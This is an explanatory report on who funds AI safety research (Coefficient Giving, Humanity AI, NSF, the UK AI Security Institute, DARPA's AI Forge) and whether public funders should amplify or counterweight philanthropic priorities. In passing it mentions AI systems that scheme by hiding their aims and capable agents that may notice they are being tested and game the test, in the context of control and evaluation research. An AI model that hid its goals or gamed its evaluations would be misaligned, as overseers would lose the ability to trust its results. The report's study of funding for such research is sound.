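# Should public AI safety funders complement philanthropic donors' priorities or counterweight them?

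## Who pays for AI safety research, and what do they pay for?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The companies that build AI do some of this research themselves. Researchers elsewhere have relied on charitable foundations for about a decade. Most of the charitable money for work on catastrophic risks comes from a handful of foundations. The largest by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments started funding AI safety research later, through grant programmes and their own research institutes.

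A public funder entering this field has two broad options. It can amplify the agenda that the dominant donors pioneered by putting public money or state resources behind it, or it can act as a counterweight by funding what those donors neglect. Arguments for either option rely on claims about money, such as that one kind of work is already well funded and another is severely underfunded. Anyone can check those claims, at least roughly.

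### Four strands of research

The catastrophic-risk agenda is research on preventing very large harms from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it or someone using it to help make a mass-casualty weapon. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is part of this agenda. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

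Sociotechnical research studies AI systems together with the people, organisations and institutions that use them or are affected by them. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists a $1 million grant to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an economic policy think tank, partly for research on how to measure AI's impact on the economy and the workforce.

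Near-term harm research covers harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or emotional dependence. The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, received $500,000 for policy research on who should be accountable for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

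Evaluation science is the study of whether tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to measure. It is much less well known than the work of running the tests. Berger and Oehlsen mention two studies that illustrate the difference in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay setting out Coefficient's strategy. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. In the other, the research organisation RAND found that the models of the day did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Both teams came from groups that Coefficient has funded, and they tested somewhat different conditions. Both studies are evaluations, while the job of evaluation science is to work out which of them, if either, predicts what a real attacker could do. A more routine example, also on Berger and Oehlsen's list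 of work they value, is research on how predictable a model's scores are on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions.

These strands overlap. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, divide the field into an AI ethics community, concerned with bias, transparency and power, and an extreme-risk community that is more technical and more worried about catastrophe. They add that people in both communities care about manipulation, privacy, job losses and independent auditing, and that the division misdescribes many individuals. Any estimate of funding by strand therefore depends a good deal on who classifies the spending.

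### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of their effectiveness, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within two decades. According to Berger and Oehlsen, there was little obvious to fund at that stage, so Coefficient paid for academic research, new institutions and training for people who might later be useful.

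Coefficient Giving's grants to the field had reached a total of $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Its giving has since accelerated. It reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people, and supporting the organisations they work in). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

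These are commitments, which can take years to spend. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. So an increase in commitments from $351 million to $1 billion does not necessarily mean that researchers' yearly budgets tripled.

Berger and Oehlsen start from how bad the worst outcome could be when they choose grants, and the risks that matter most to them are catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They sort their grantmaking under three headings. "Visibility" covers ways of finding out what AI systems can do, including tests for dangerous abilities and for scheming, where a system hides its aims. "Safeguards" covers technical defences and proposals for law and company policy. "Capacity" covers fellowships, courses and institutions that train more people to do the work. They also deliberately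 fund experts who disagree with them, and once gave the top prize in their essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged their thinking.

They say openly that they often find proposed rules aimed at smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and that they are usually sceptical of regulation that would do nothing about worst cases. A funder could hold this view about law and still pay for research on smaller-scale harms, but the view does fit a portfolio in which present harms come second.

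Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grants themselves, though it also has open calls for training programmes, events and new organisations. One of these, Project Tailwind, invites people to found AI safety organisations with funding that can exceed $200 million, and automatically screens out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Decisions have become quick. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

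### The other donors in the same field

The fullest public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder, a website where donors publicly back projects. The bulletin's figures for money given in 2025 and expected in 2026 are below, with the basis for each forecast.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
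|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Post by a senior staff member |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Stated ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
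| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
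| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Manifund's estimate |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient supplying more than half in both years. The 2026 total is only a rough guide because it mixes grants already made with targets and hopes. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also has to cover animal welfare. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its figure is largely other people's money.

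Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot, which trains newcomers to the field, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants too. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's website. Manifund judges that this double counting does not change the overall picture much, which seems right because the intermediaries are so small compared with Coefficient.

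Coefficient's own 2025 figure is lower than the one in the table because the two count different things. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two entire funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Those lists are also incomplete. They omit the Resolution grant, for example, though it dates from 2026 and so does not affect the 2025 figure.

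The smaller donors have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was for a long time the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The fund relies on part-time recommenders to assess applications. Tallinn's priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Astralis works on safety capacity in Asia and Europe. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academics, and in 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 research projects.

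Researchers without connections will find much of this money hard to get. Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety work. The programmes that are open and quick are mostly small. BlueDot, for example, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in about five days.

### The foundations that fund work on AI's social effects

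A second group of foundations came to AI from civil rights, labour, education and the arts. Ten of them launched a coalition called Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025) and promised $500 million over five years. The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment.

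MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Humanity AI's examples for security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Coefficient uses the word differently, to include keeping dangerous AI systems from spreading to people who would misuse them.

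The $500 million is spread over five years, so it averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Most of the announced money will go out as grants that each foundation makes itself, in line with the shared priorities. The pooled fund has so far been modest. Its first grants, in May 2026, totaled $8 million, with ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for AI Civics, a project under the research institute Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is made and used. According to the Ford Foundation, the recipients include the Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil liberties; the Pulitzer Center, for training journalists to report on AI; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which connects researchers working with their own communities.

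In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced an open call offering a further $10 million for community-led projects in education, labour and culture. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are mainly research and do nothing to advance community leadership and action. Evaluations that centre overlooked communities are eligible, as are methods of auditing whether AI systems work as intended, so some evaluation science could qualify. But much of the coalition's $500 million pays for organising, advocacy and journalism, so a government that counted all of it as funding for sociotechnical research would badly overestimate the supply.

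Three of the members have published their own figures. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in grants alongside the coalition in February 2026, and research institutions do better in these grants. It gave $2 million each to the Brookings Institution, to AI Now for work on national security, and to the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science. MacArthur's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes the aim of the foundation's wider programme as oversight that looks at how AI systems affect people and communities.

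The Ford Foundation's spending on AI is harder to determine. Its *U.S. and International Strategy* puts the technology programme's annual budget at $14 million, but that covers much besides AI. The figure may also be several years old, since the page is undated and lists a fund for 2020 to 2022.

Omidyar Network (2023), the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, announced an initial investment of $30 million in the responsible development of generative AI. More than two years later, AP's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026) gave the same figure for that portfolio. Omidyar Network's incoming chief executive, Michele Jawando, told AP that she wants to consult underrepresented communities, influence state legislatures and support research that helps AI benefit ordinary people. One partner, the Model Alliance, championed a New York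 law that requires companies to get fashion workers' consent before creating digital replicas of them.

The OpenAI Foundation also belongs partly to this group. Apart from its safety grants, it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States in December 2025, and OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) announces another $50 million for 2026. The money is meant to strengthen local groups and help them benefit from AI, and little of it appears to fund research on AI's harms.

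### Companies and governments

Companies' spending on their own safety teams is the largest gap in this accounting. It is hard to total because the same engineer may do both safety work and ordinary product development. Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to track. According to Manifund, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Neither sum includes in-house budgets, which could well be larger.

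Individual public grant programmes are small compared with the dominant donors. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million, including money from private backers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. That is a few per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, though more than Humanity AI's pooled fund had awarded or put on offer by September. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. These two programmes give a sense of the scale of a typical funding decision, but they are far from a full count of government spending, which would also include the staff and running costs of public institutes.

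### The next unit of money

Marginal return is the good that the next unit of money does, rather than the average unit. A household's first smoke alarm may save the family, while its fifth adds almost nothing, even though the average benefit per alarm still looks high for the price.

The size of a research budget does not show how much good the next grant would do. Further money for the catastrophic-risk agenda could be useful even at a billion dollars a year, since the problem may be big enough to absorb several billion. Conversely, another grant for evaluation science might do little good despite the field's small budget, because there may be few people ready to use it well. Campos and Schiff describe a related habit among extreme-risk donors, who ask what would have happened without the grant. If Alice wins funding for work that ten other teams are already pursuing, they might have reached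 her results anyway, in which case her grant achieved less than her publications suggest.

Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor, says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people available to work on them. It also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including some good ones, so that it can focus on the most important bets. So there is fundable work on the catastrophic-risk agenda that the biggest donor will not pay for. We can't judge from budgets how good that work is compared with the best unfunded proposal on discrimination or on the validity of safety tests.

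## What would each position have a government do, and what have governments done?

A government that accepted either position would still have to decide what to pay for, because each position covers more than one policy. Suppose a donor already pays a laboratory to test whether language models can help someone make a biological weapon, and a government wants to do something for AI safety research. It could follow any of four policies:

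- (a) More money for the same projects. The government gives the laboratory a second grant, or pays for the next applicants on the donor's list.
- (b) The same agenda, with what only a state can add. The government shares classified knowledge of how past weapons programmes went, so that the testers know which of a model's answers would really help an attacker. Or it passes a law that makes companies hand over new models for testing.
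- (c) Neglected work within catastrophic risk. The government pays statisticians to find out whether the laboratory's tests predict what a real attacker could do, or sociologists to study how companies behave when a test goes badly.
- (d) Neglected work on other risks. The government leaves biological weapons to the donor and pays for research on discrimination by hiring software, or on fraud with cloned voices.

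Policies (a) and (b) amplify the dominant donors' agenda, and (d) is a counterweight to it. People who agree on that can still disagree about (c). Someone who thinks the donors picked the right risks but the wrong projects will see (c) as a counterweight because it corrects their judgement about methods, but someone who thinks they have overrated catastrophic risks will see it as amplifying the same agenda through new academics. The donors might welcome (c), since Berger and Oehlsen already count some evaluation science as work they value.

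This disagreement is partly about a label, but it has practical consequences. A minister who promised a counterweight and then funded only (c) would have nothing to offer researchers who study discrimination. If the promise had been to amplify donors' priorities, the same funding might disappoint laboratories hoping for a second grant.

The line between (a) and (b) depends on what a donor could do alone. A donor with a billion dollars can always give more money, but it can't clear a researcher to read secret intelligence or order a company to open its servers. Some resources fall in between because they seem like things only a state would provide until someone else offers them. Computing time is one example, now that Nvidia has promised British researchers so much of it.

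### What it means to complement a donor

The word "complement" is confusing here. In ordinary speech, you complement someone's work by doing the part they leave out. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to join the American programme of that name, uses the word this way when it promises to complement commercial research rather than duplicate it. In this sense, a government that acts as a counterweight complements the donors. But "complementing the donors' priorities" could equally mean backing them, and "amplifying" is a clearer word for that.

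Economists use "complement" in a stricter sense. Two activities are complements if doing more of one makes an extra unit of the other more productive. Let F(x, y) be the useful knowledge that results when donors spend x on running safety tests and a government spends y on checking whether the tests are valid. The two are complements if ∂²F/∂x∂y > 0, meaning the marginal return on y rises with x, and substitutes if the derivative is negative.

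Suppose a government funds a study of validity that makes every test in use one-fifth more informative. The study is worth two extra tests if donors have paid for ten, four if they have paid for twenty, and nothing if they have paid for none. The donors' spending raises the value of the government's, even though the two pay for different things.

Amplifying can fail this test. If a donor has paid one team to run an experiment and a government pays a second team to run the same one, the second result is useful as a check but probably adds less than the first. A third and fourth add less still. But classified knowledge about weapons could make all of the donor's tests more informative, so policy (b) can both amplify the donors' agenda and be an economic complement to their spending. Whether two kinds of work are complements is a factual question that has to be answered case by case.

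In 2000 Dennis Young, an American scholar of nonprofit organisations, used "complementary" in yet another sense when he distinguished three relations between governments and nonprofits. In a supplementary relation, nonprofits pay for public goods that some people want and the government does not provide, so they have less to do when the government spends more. In a complementary relation, the two are partners. Typically the government supplies much of the money and nonprofits deliver the service, so government and nonprofit spending tend to rise together. In an adversarial relation, nonprofits press the government to change its policies or account for its actions, while the government tries to influence nonprofits through regulation. Young thought several of these relations could hold at once.

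His scheme treats government as the main provider and describes how nonprofits fit around it. Those roles have to be swapped for AI safety research outside the companies, because the donors came first and the largest of them still commits far more than any single public grant programme. A government that acts as a counterweight is supplementary to the donors, because it pays for what they leave out, while one that pools money with them is complementary. The adversarial relation also exists, because Coefficient Giving funds proposals for AI law and policy. A government may therefore share a grant programme with a donor while the donor's grantees lobby it to change the law.

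Young's categories describe who works with whom, but they do not determine what gets funded. A donor and a state can work closely together and still fund research quite unlike the donor's usual grants.

### A joint programme of the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds university research, ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A learning-enabled system is one that includes machine learning, and could be a chatbot or the controls of a power grid. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gave a planned budget of $20 million over two years, with about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

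Applicants had to state in plain English what it would mean for their system to be safe, identify the conditions under which that safety would hold, and support the claim with experiments or mathematical proof. Larger projects also needed a plan for experiments on an actual system, and NSF would return a larger proposal without review if it lacked this plan. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and work that would make systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate.

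Parts of NSF's call resembled donors' descriptions of the catastrophic-risk agenda. Its examples of dangerous failures included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that testing from outside would miss. But NSF also had in mind systems already used in medicine, criminal justice and finance.

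Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. This is a quarter of the planned $20 million, if NSF counted the grant towards that total. Employees of the two donors could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. But the donors had already helped set the programme's subject, since NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three organisations.

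NSF then announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, most of which concern autonomous machines or the mathematics of controlling them. A Princeton team planned a monitor that would watch robots and self-driving cars continuously and intervene when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and to use them to improve the software. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, focused on electrical power systems. Only two of the summaries are plainly about generative AI. One describes a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The other describes a plan by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois to develop algorithms that check the safety of AI programs that generate sequences, which they hoped would,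 among other things, prevent bias and discrimination.

This policy is hard to classify. Judging by the sponsors and the stated purpose, it was (a), since a public agency and a dominant donor jointly funded research that the donor regarded as part of its own agenda. But much of the money went to problems such as self-driving cars, where an accident is terrible for the people involved but is not a catastrophe in the donors' sense. That points towards (d), although most advocates of a counterweight have social questions in mind rather than problems like these.

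The best case for (a) is that NSF asked for general theories that would apply beyond specific problems and to state-of-the-art learning systems. A method that guarantees a robot will stay within safe limits might one day help with a much more capable AI agent. It might also fail to transfer, because it may need a precise description of what counts as unsafe. Engineers can write that description for a car's distance from a pedestrian, but nobody can yet write it for an agent with internet access. The classification therefore depends partly on whether such methods transfer, a technical question the projects were meant to help answer.

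It is also unclear which funder amplified the other, because public money went to one of Open Philanthropy's priorities while Open Philanthropy gave money to a public programme that NSF administered under its own rules for proposals and awards.

### Two British programmes with different aims

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and does its own research. It has also run two grant programmes on quite different subjects. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants, first announced at an international summit in Seoul, funded research on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and financial markets. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 projects won seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The programme therefore awarded at most £4 million.

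More than 300 applications came in. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut the list to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged those on merit and likely impact, and the institute then made the final choice.

Many of the winning projects were unlike those Coefficient Giving typically funds in AI. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London proposed to study how people in workplaces can counter the risks of AI. The Alan Turing Institute looked at disinformation made with AI during security incidents, when a false story might set off a riot. A team at Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology worked on models that can tell where a photograph was taken, an ability useful to stalkers. A project at Ulster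 University looked at the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.

Going by titles alone, about 14 of the 20 projects deal with work, public services, misinformation, privacy or the risks of AI in a particular industry. The other six are closer to technical AI safety. Three are about how AI agents cooperate or compete. The other three are about agents that operate a computer, ways to keep data confidential while a model processes it, and how an AI system should choose between options when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

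Some of the fourteen are hard to place. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham proposed a process for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them. The project is sociotechnical research on today's systems, so it fits (d). But some of the methods for working out why an AI system contributed to a series of misdiagnoses would presumably also work after a near-catastrophe, so a funder worried only about catastrophe might also want the project and file it under (c).

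Overall the programme belongs under (d). The institute said it wanted society to be more resilient as AI spreads through important services, and did not mention in its announcement what donors were or weren't funding. The grants had something like the effect of a counterweight, but apparently not by design, as a full counterweight would be.

The institute's Alignment Project is much larger and is central to the donors' agenda. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is nearly seven times the maximum possible cost of the systemic grants. Some of the money is private, but we can't calculate the public share because the announcement doesn't say how much the other partners gave.

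The partners include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, two British public research funders, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and two of the smaller donors to AI safety, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of alignment, is not on the list, so the largest public programme devoted to alignment in this group has no declared money from it. This has limited bearing on the classification, because a government can amplify a donor's agenda without taking the donor's money, just as NSF could take the money and fund something different.

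The AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. Dividing the £27 million by 60 gives an average award of £450,000. Both British programmes rejected more than nine applicants in ten, so neither kind of research lacked applicants, although these figures don't measure the quality of the rejected proposals.

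The institute picked out three projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have no hidden aims of its own.
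- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. They are also interested in "memory design", since developers can make an AI system forget something deliberately and nobody can do that with a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new way to train models. With today's methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result easier to predict and to steer.

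All three are alignment research, so the subject matches (a). But economists do not usually receive AI safety grants, and if the dominant donors had mostly overlooked them, part of this programme was (c). The institute says it deliberately drew on fields including economics, mathematics and cognitive science. To settle this, one would have to know how many of the 60 teams already had donor funding or could have got it.

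There is also a case for (b), but it is weaker than one might expect from a government body with unusual access to AI companies. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, successful applicants can get cloud computing time and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The institute has priority access to leading models, but it does not list that access among the benefits for grant holders. A wealthy foundation could offer computing time and advice too, though it might find it harder to get several governments and rival AI companies to pay into one fund for outside researchers.

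The programme also has a personal link to the dominant donors. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, is on the seven-member advisory board named in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood. Bengio, whose nonprofit won one of the grants, is also on the board. The institute's account of how it chose the projects does not mention the board, so the link is evidence only of shared advisers.

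In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open in the summer. By August the AI Security Institute had posted a notice that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute gave no reason but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A researcher who had planned around the second round would have had to look for another funder, quite possibly one of the dominant donors.

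### AI Forge and the question of who neglects what

AI Forge is the American programme with the most explicit argument from neglect, but the argument concerns neglect by companies. DARPA and NSF work on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI testing and standards. According to DARPA, national security systems have to work in life-or-death situations, often faster than people can supervise them. DARPA argues that companies have little commercial reason to solve the resulting research problems, which are therefore "underfunded and under-explored".

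In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met and agreed on a list of 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The NSF says the partners will revisit the list every six months. Interpretability is research on why a model behaves as it does. Control means keeping a system within limits and correcting it quickly when it strays. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack, a subject the NSF excluded from its earlier programme with Open Philanthropy.

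Much of this could fit the catastrophic-risk agenda. One of the control challenges is to design secure "sandboxes", closed environments for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy because its goals may differ from its operator's. Another is to find ways to intervene while an agent is working, for example by taking away its tools mid-task. A third concerns systems that learn an ability in training and then apply it to the wrong goal in a new situation. Redwood Research and other grantees of the dominant donors work on closely related problems.

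AI Forge may well be a counterweight to industry, but it also amplifies philanthropy. Whether research is neglected depends on whose funding is being considered. DARPA compares its challenges with what companies pay for, and by that standard the case that they are neglected looks reasonable. But choosing between amplifying donors' priorities and counterweighting them requires a comparison with what donors fund, and by that standard interpretability and control are among the better-funded subjects in the field.

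*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for universities to take part, also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the catastrophic-risk community, so someone evidently expected that community to be interested.

Policy (b) fits AI Forge better than it fits the Alignment Project, because the defence and intelligence agencies bring problems that private funders rarely see from the inside. The work on sandboxes, for instance, includes stopping an agent from leaking information when it handles data at different levels of classification. Only a state could provide the agencies' knowledge of their own missions. DARPA also promises university researchers access to leading models and large amounts of computing power, but part of that comes from companies, so again others could arrange it too.

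At least two of the challenges are evaluation science, which would place them under (c). In one, DARPA wants a set of tests that predict real-world performance, because it says today's benchmarks do not do so credibly and capable agents may notice they are being tested and game the test. In the other, it wants ways to check whether human or automated judges of AI-generated science are reliable when the AI knows more than the experts do. The results might apply to safety tests generally, although DARPA measures success by how well a system performs on a mission. None of the programme's three areas is about jobs, discrimination or fraud, so there is little sign of (d).

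The programme's eventual size is uncertain. A US Department of War press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million without stating the period or who will pay. DARPA initially described projects of up to a year, costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round's limit was $1.5 million including overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website. If the whole $40 million went to awards of that size, it would fund about 26.

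Each university can submit one short proposal per round. Riverside Research administers the programme and passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" before making the final selection. Teams must normally release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so researchers elsewhere, including the donors' grantees, could build on it. But only US universities and military academies can take part, and only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects. These rules are one way state involvement narrows the choice of teams, since a donor can fund the best team in any country.

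The projects last only 12 months, which suits a prototype sandbox better than a multi-year study of how soldiers come to rely on an AI system, even if such a study would count as predictive evaluation.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. By late August 2026 the first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the programme's website still showed no active projects. DARPA's own page listed no awards in late October either. For now, AI Forge can be classified only by its plans, and its awards may differ a lot from those plans, as the earlier NSF programme's awards did from its call for proposals.

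### Sorting the programmes

The table below classifies programmes by the subject of their research, using the catastrophic-risk agenda as the baseline. A different rule would change how some programmes are classified. For example, NSF's programme is one of the more doubtful cases by subject, but it would be the clearest case of amplification if we classified programmes by their partners.

The three programmes that mostly amplify donors' priorities are each bigger than the one that acts as a counterweight. However, this comparison covers only programmes labelled as AI safety. Research councils also pay lawyers, doctors and social scientists to study AI through ordinary grants, and counting those grants in full would probably make governments look more like a counterweight.

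| Programme | Money | Main policy | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9m announced, of $20m planned; Open Philanthropy recommended $5m | (a) | Doubtful. Most projects are about robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems, which points towards (d) |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | £4m at most | (d) | Fairly clear by subject. About six of the 20 projects are closer to (a) or (c), and the counterweight seems unintended |
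| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI | (a) | Fairly clear by subject. Partly (c) if donors had overlooked the economists and other newcomers; a weak case for (b) |
| AI Forge (US) | $40m reported, period unknown | (b) | Doubtful until there are awards. At least two of the 15 challenges fit (c) |

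## Why should public money amplify the agenda that philanthropy started?

Three of the four programmes in that table mostly back subjects that the dominant donors favour. The general argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Preventing a catastrophe is a public good, and neither companies nor donors will pay for enough of it.
2. Donors have already taken the risk of finding out which research directions are promising.
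3. Those directions are still short of money.
4. A state can bring things that donors can't, such as legal powers, access to company models, secure facilities and long-term budgets.

These premises don't all support the same policy. If the agenda is short of money, a government can help by paying for more of the same projects, which is policy (a). If the agenda has plenty of money but nobody can make companies open their models to testers, only policy (b) makes much sense. So someone can reject the claim that the agenda is short of money and still want governments to amplify it.

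### Who would pay to prevent a catastrophe?

A public good is available to everyone once it is available to anyone, and one more user adds nothing to its cost. In a 2013 essay for Boston Review, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, gives the example of a well-lit harbour, where a shipowner who refuses to pay for the light can still steer by it.

If published research on keeping AI agents under control prevents a disaster, it protects people who never paid for it and can't be charged for it. Let B(x) be the expected worldwide loss, in dollars, that spending x on this research would prevent. Ideally, spending would rise until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of loss, so that B′(x) = 1. But a company that would bear only a fraction s of the loss stops when sB′(x) = 1. If it would bear 2 per cent, it stops when another dollar of research would still prevent $50 of loss,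 mostly to other people.

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The argument for public money is more convincing for dangers that don't make the product worse, such as a chatbot's willingness to help a terrorist with virology.

A donor who cares equally about everyone counts the whole loss, so s = 1, but has limited money and may want to spend it on malaria too. A government can raise far more through taxes, but if it cares only about its own citizens, it counts only part of the loss, as the company does. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so if a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, a selfish British government would stop spending even earlier than the company. It would still pay for the very best projects, and it could do better by sharing the cost with other governments,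 as the Alignment Project does.

Voters may not ask for this spending either. Reich points out that politicians tend to fund the public goods that a majority wants. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, cited in an essay on the blog The Counterfactual, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. Most Americans do tell pollsters that they favour AI safety rules, but that doesn't mean they consider them more important than the cost of living.

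Research on discrimination or fraud is also a public good, so none of this favours the catastrophic-risk agenda over it. A published method for detecting biased hiring software, for example, also helps people who didn't pay for it. A funder who prefers the donors' agenda has to think that the losses it could prevent are much larger or that its research is more likely to prevent them.

The evidence on the size of these risks comes partly from forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey in which experts and successful forecasters estimated that an AI system able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities. The fivefold increase is still a guess, however, and someone who distrusts such guesses has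 less reason to accept the ranking of risks.

### Foundations as the state's experimenters

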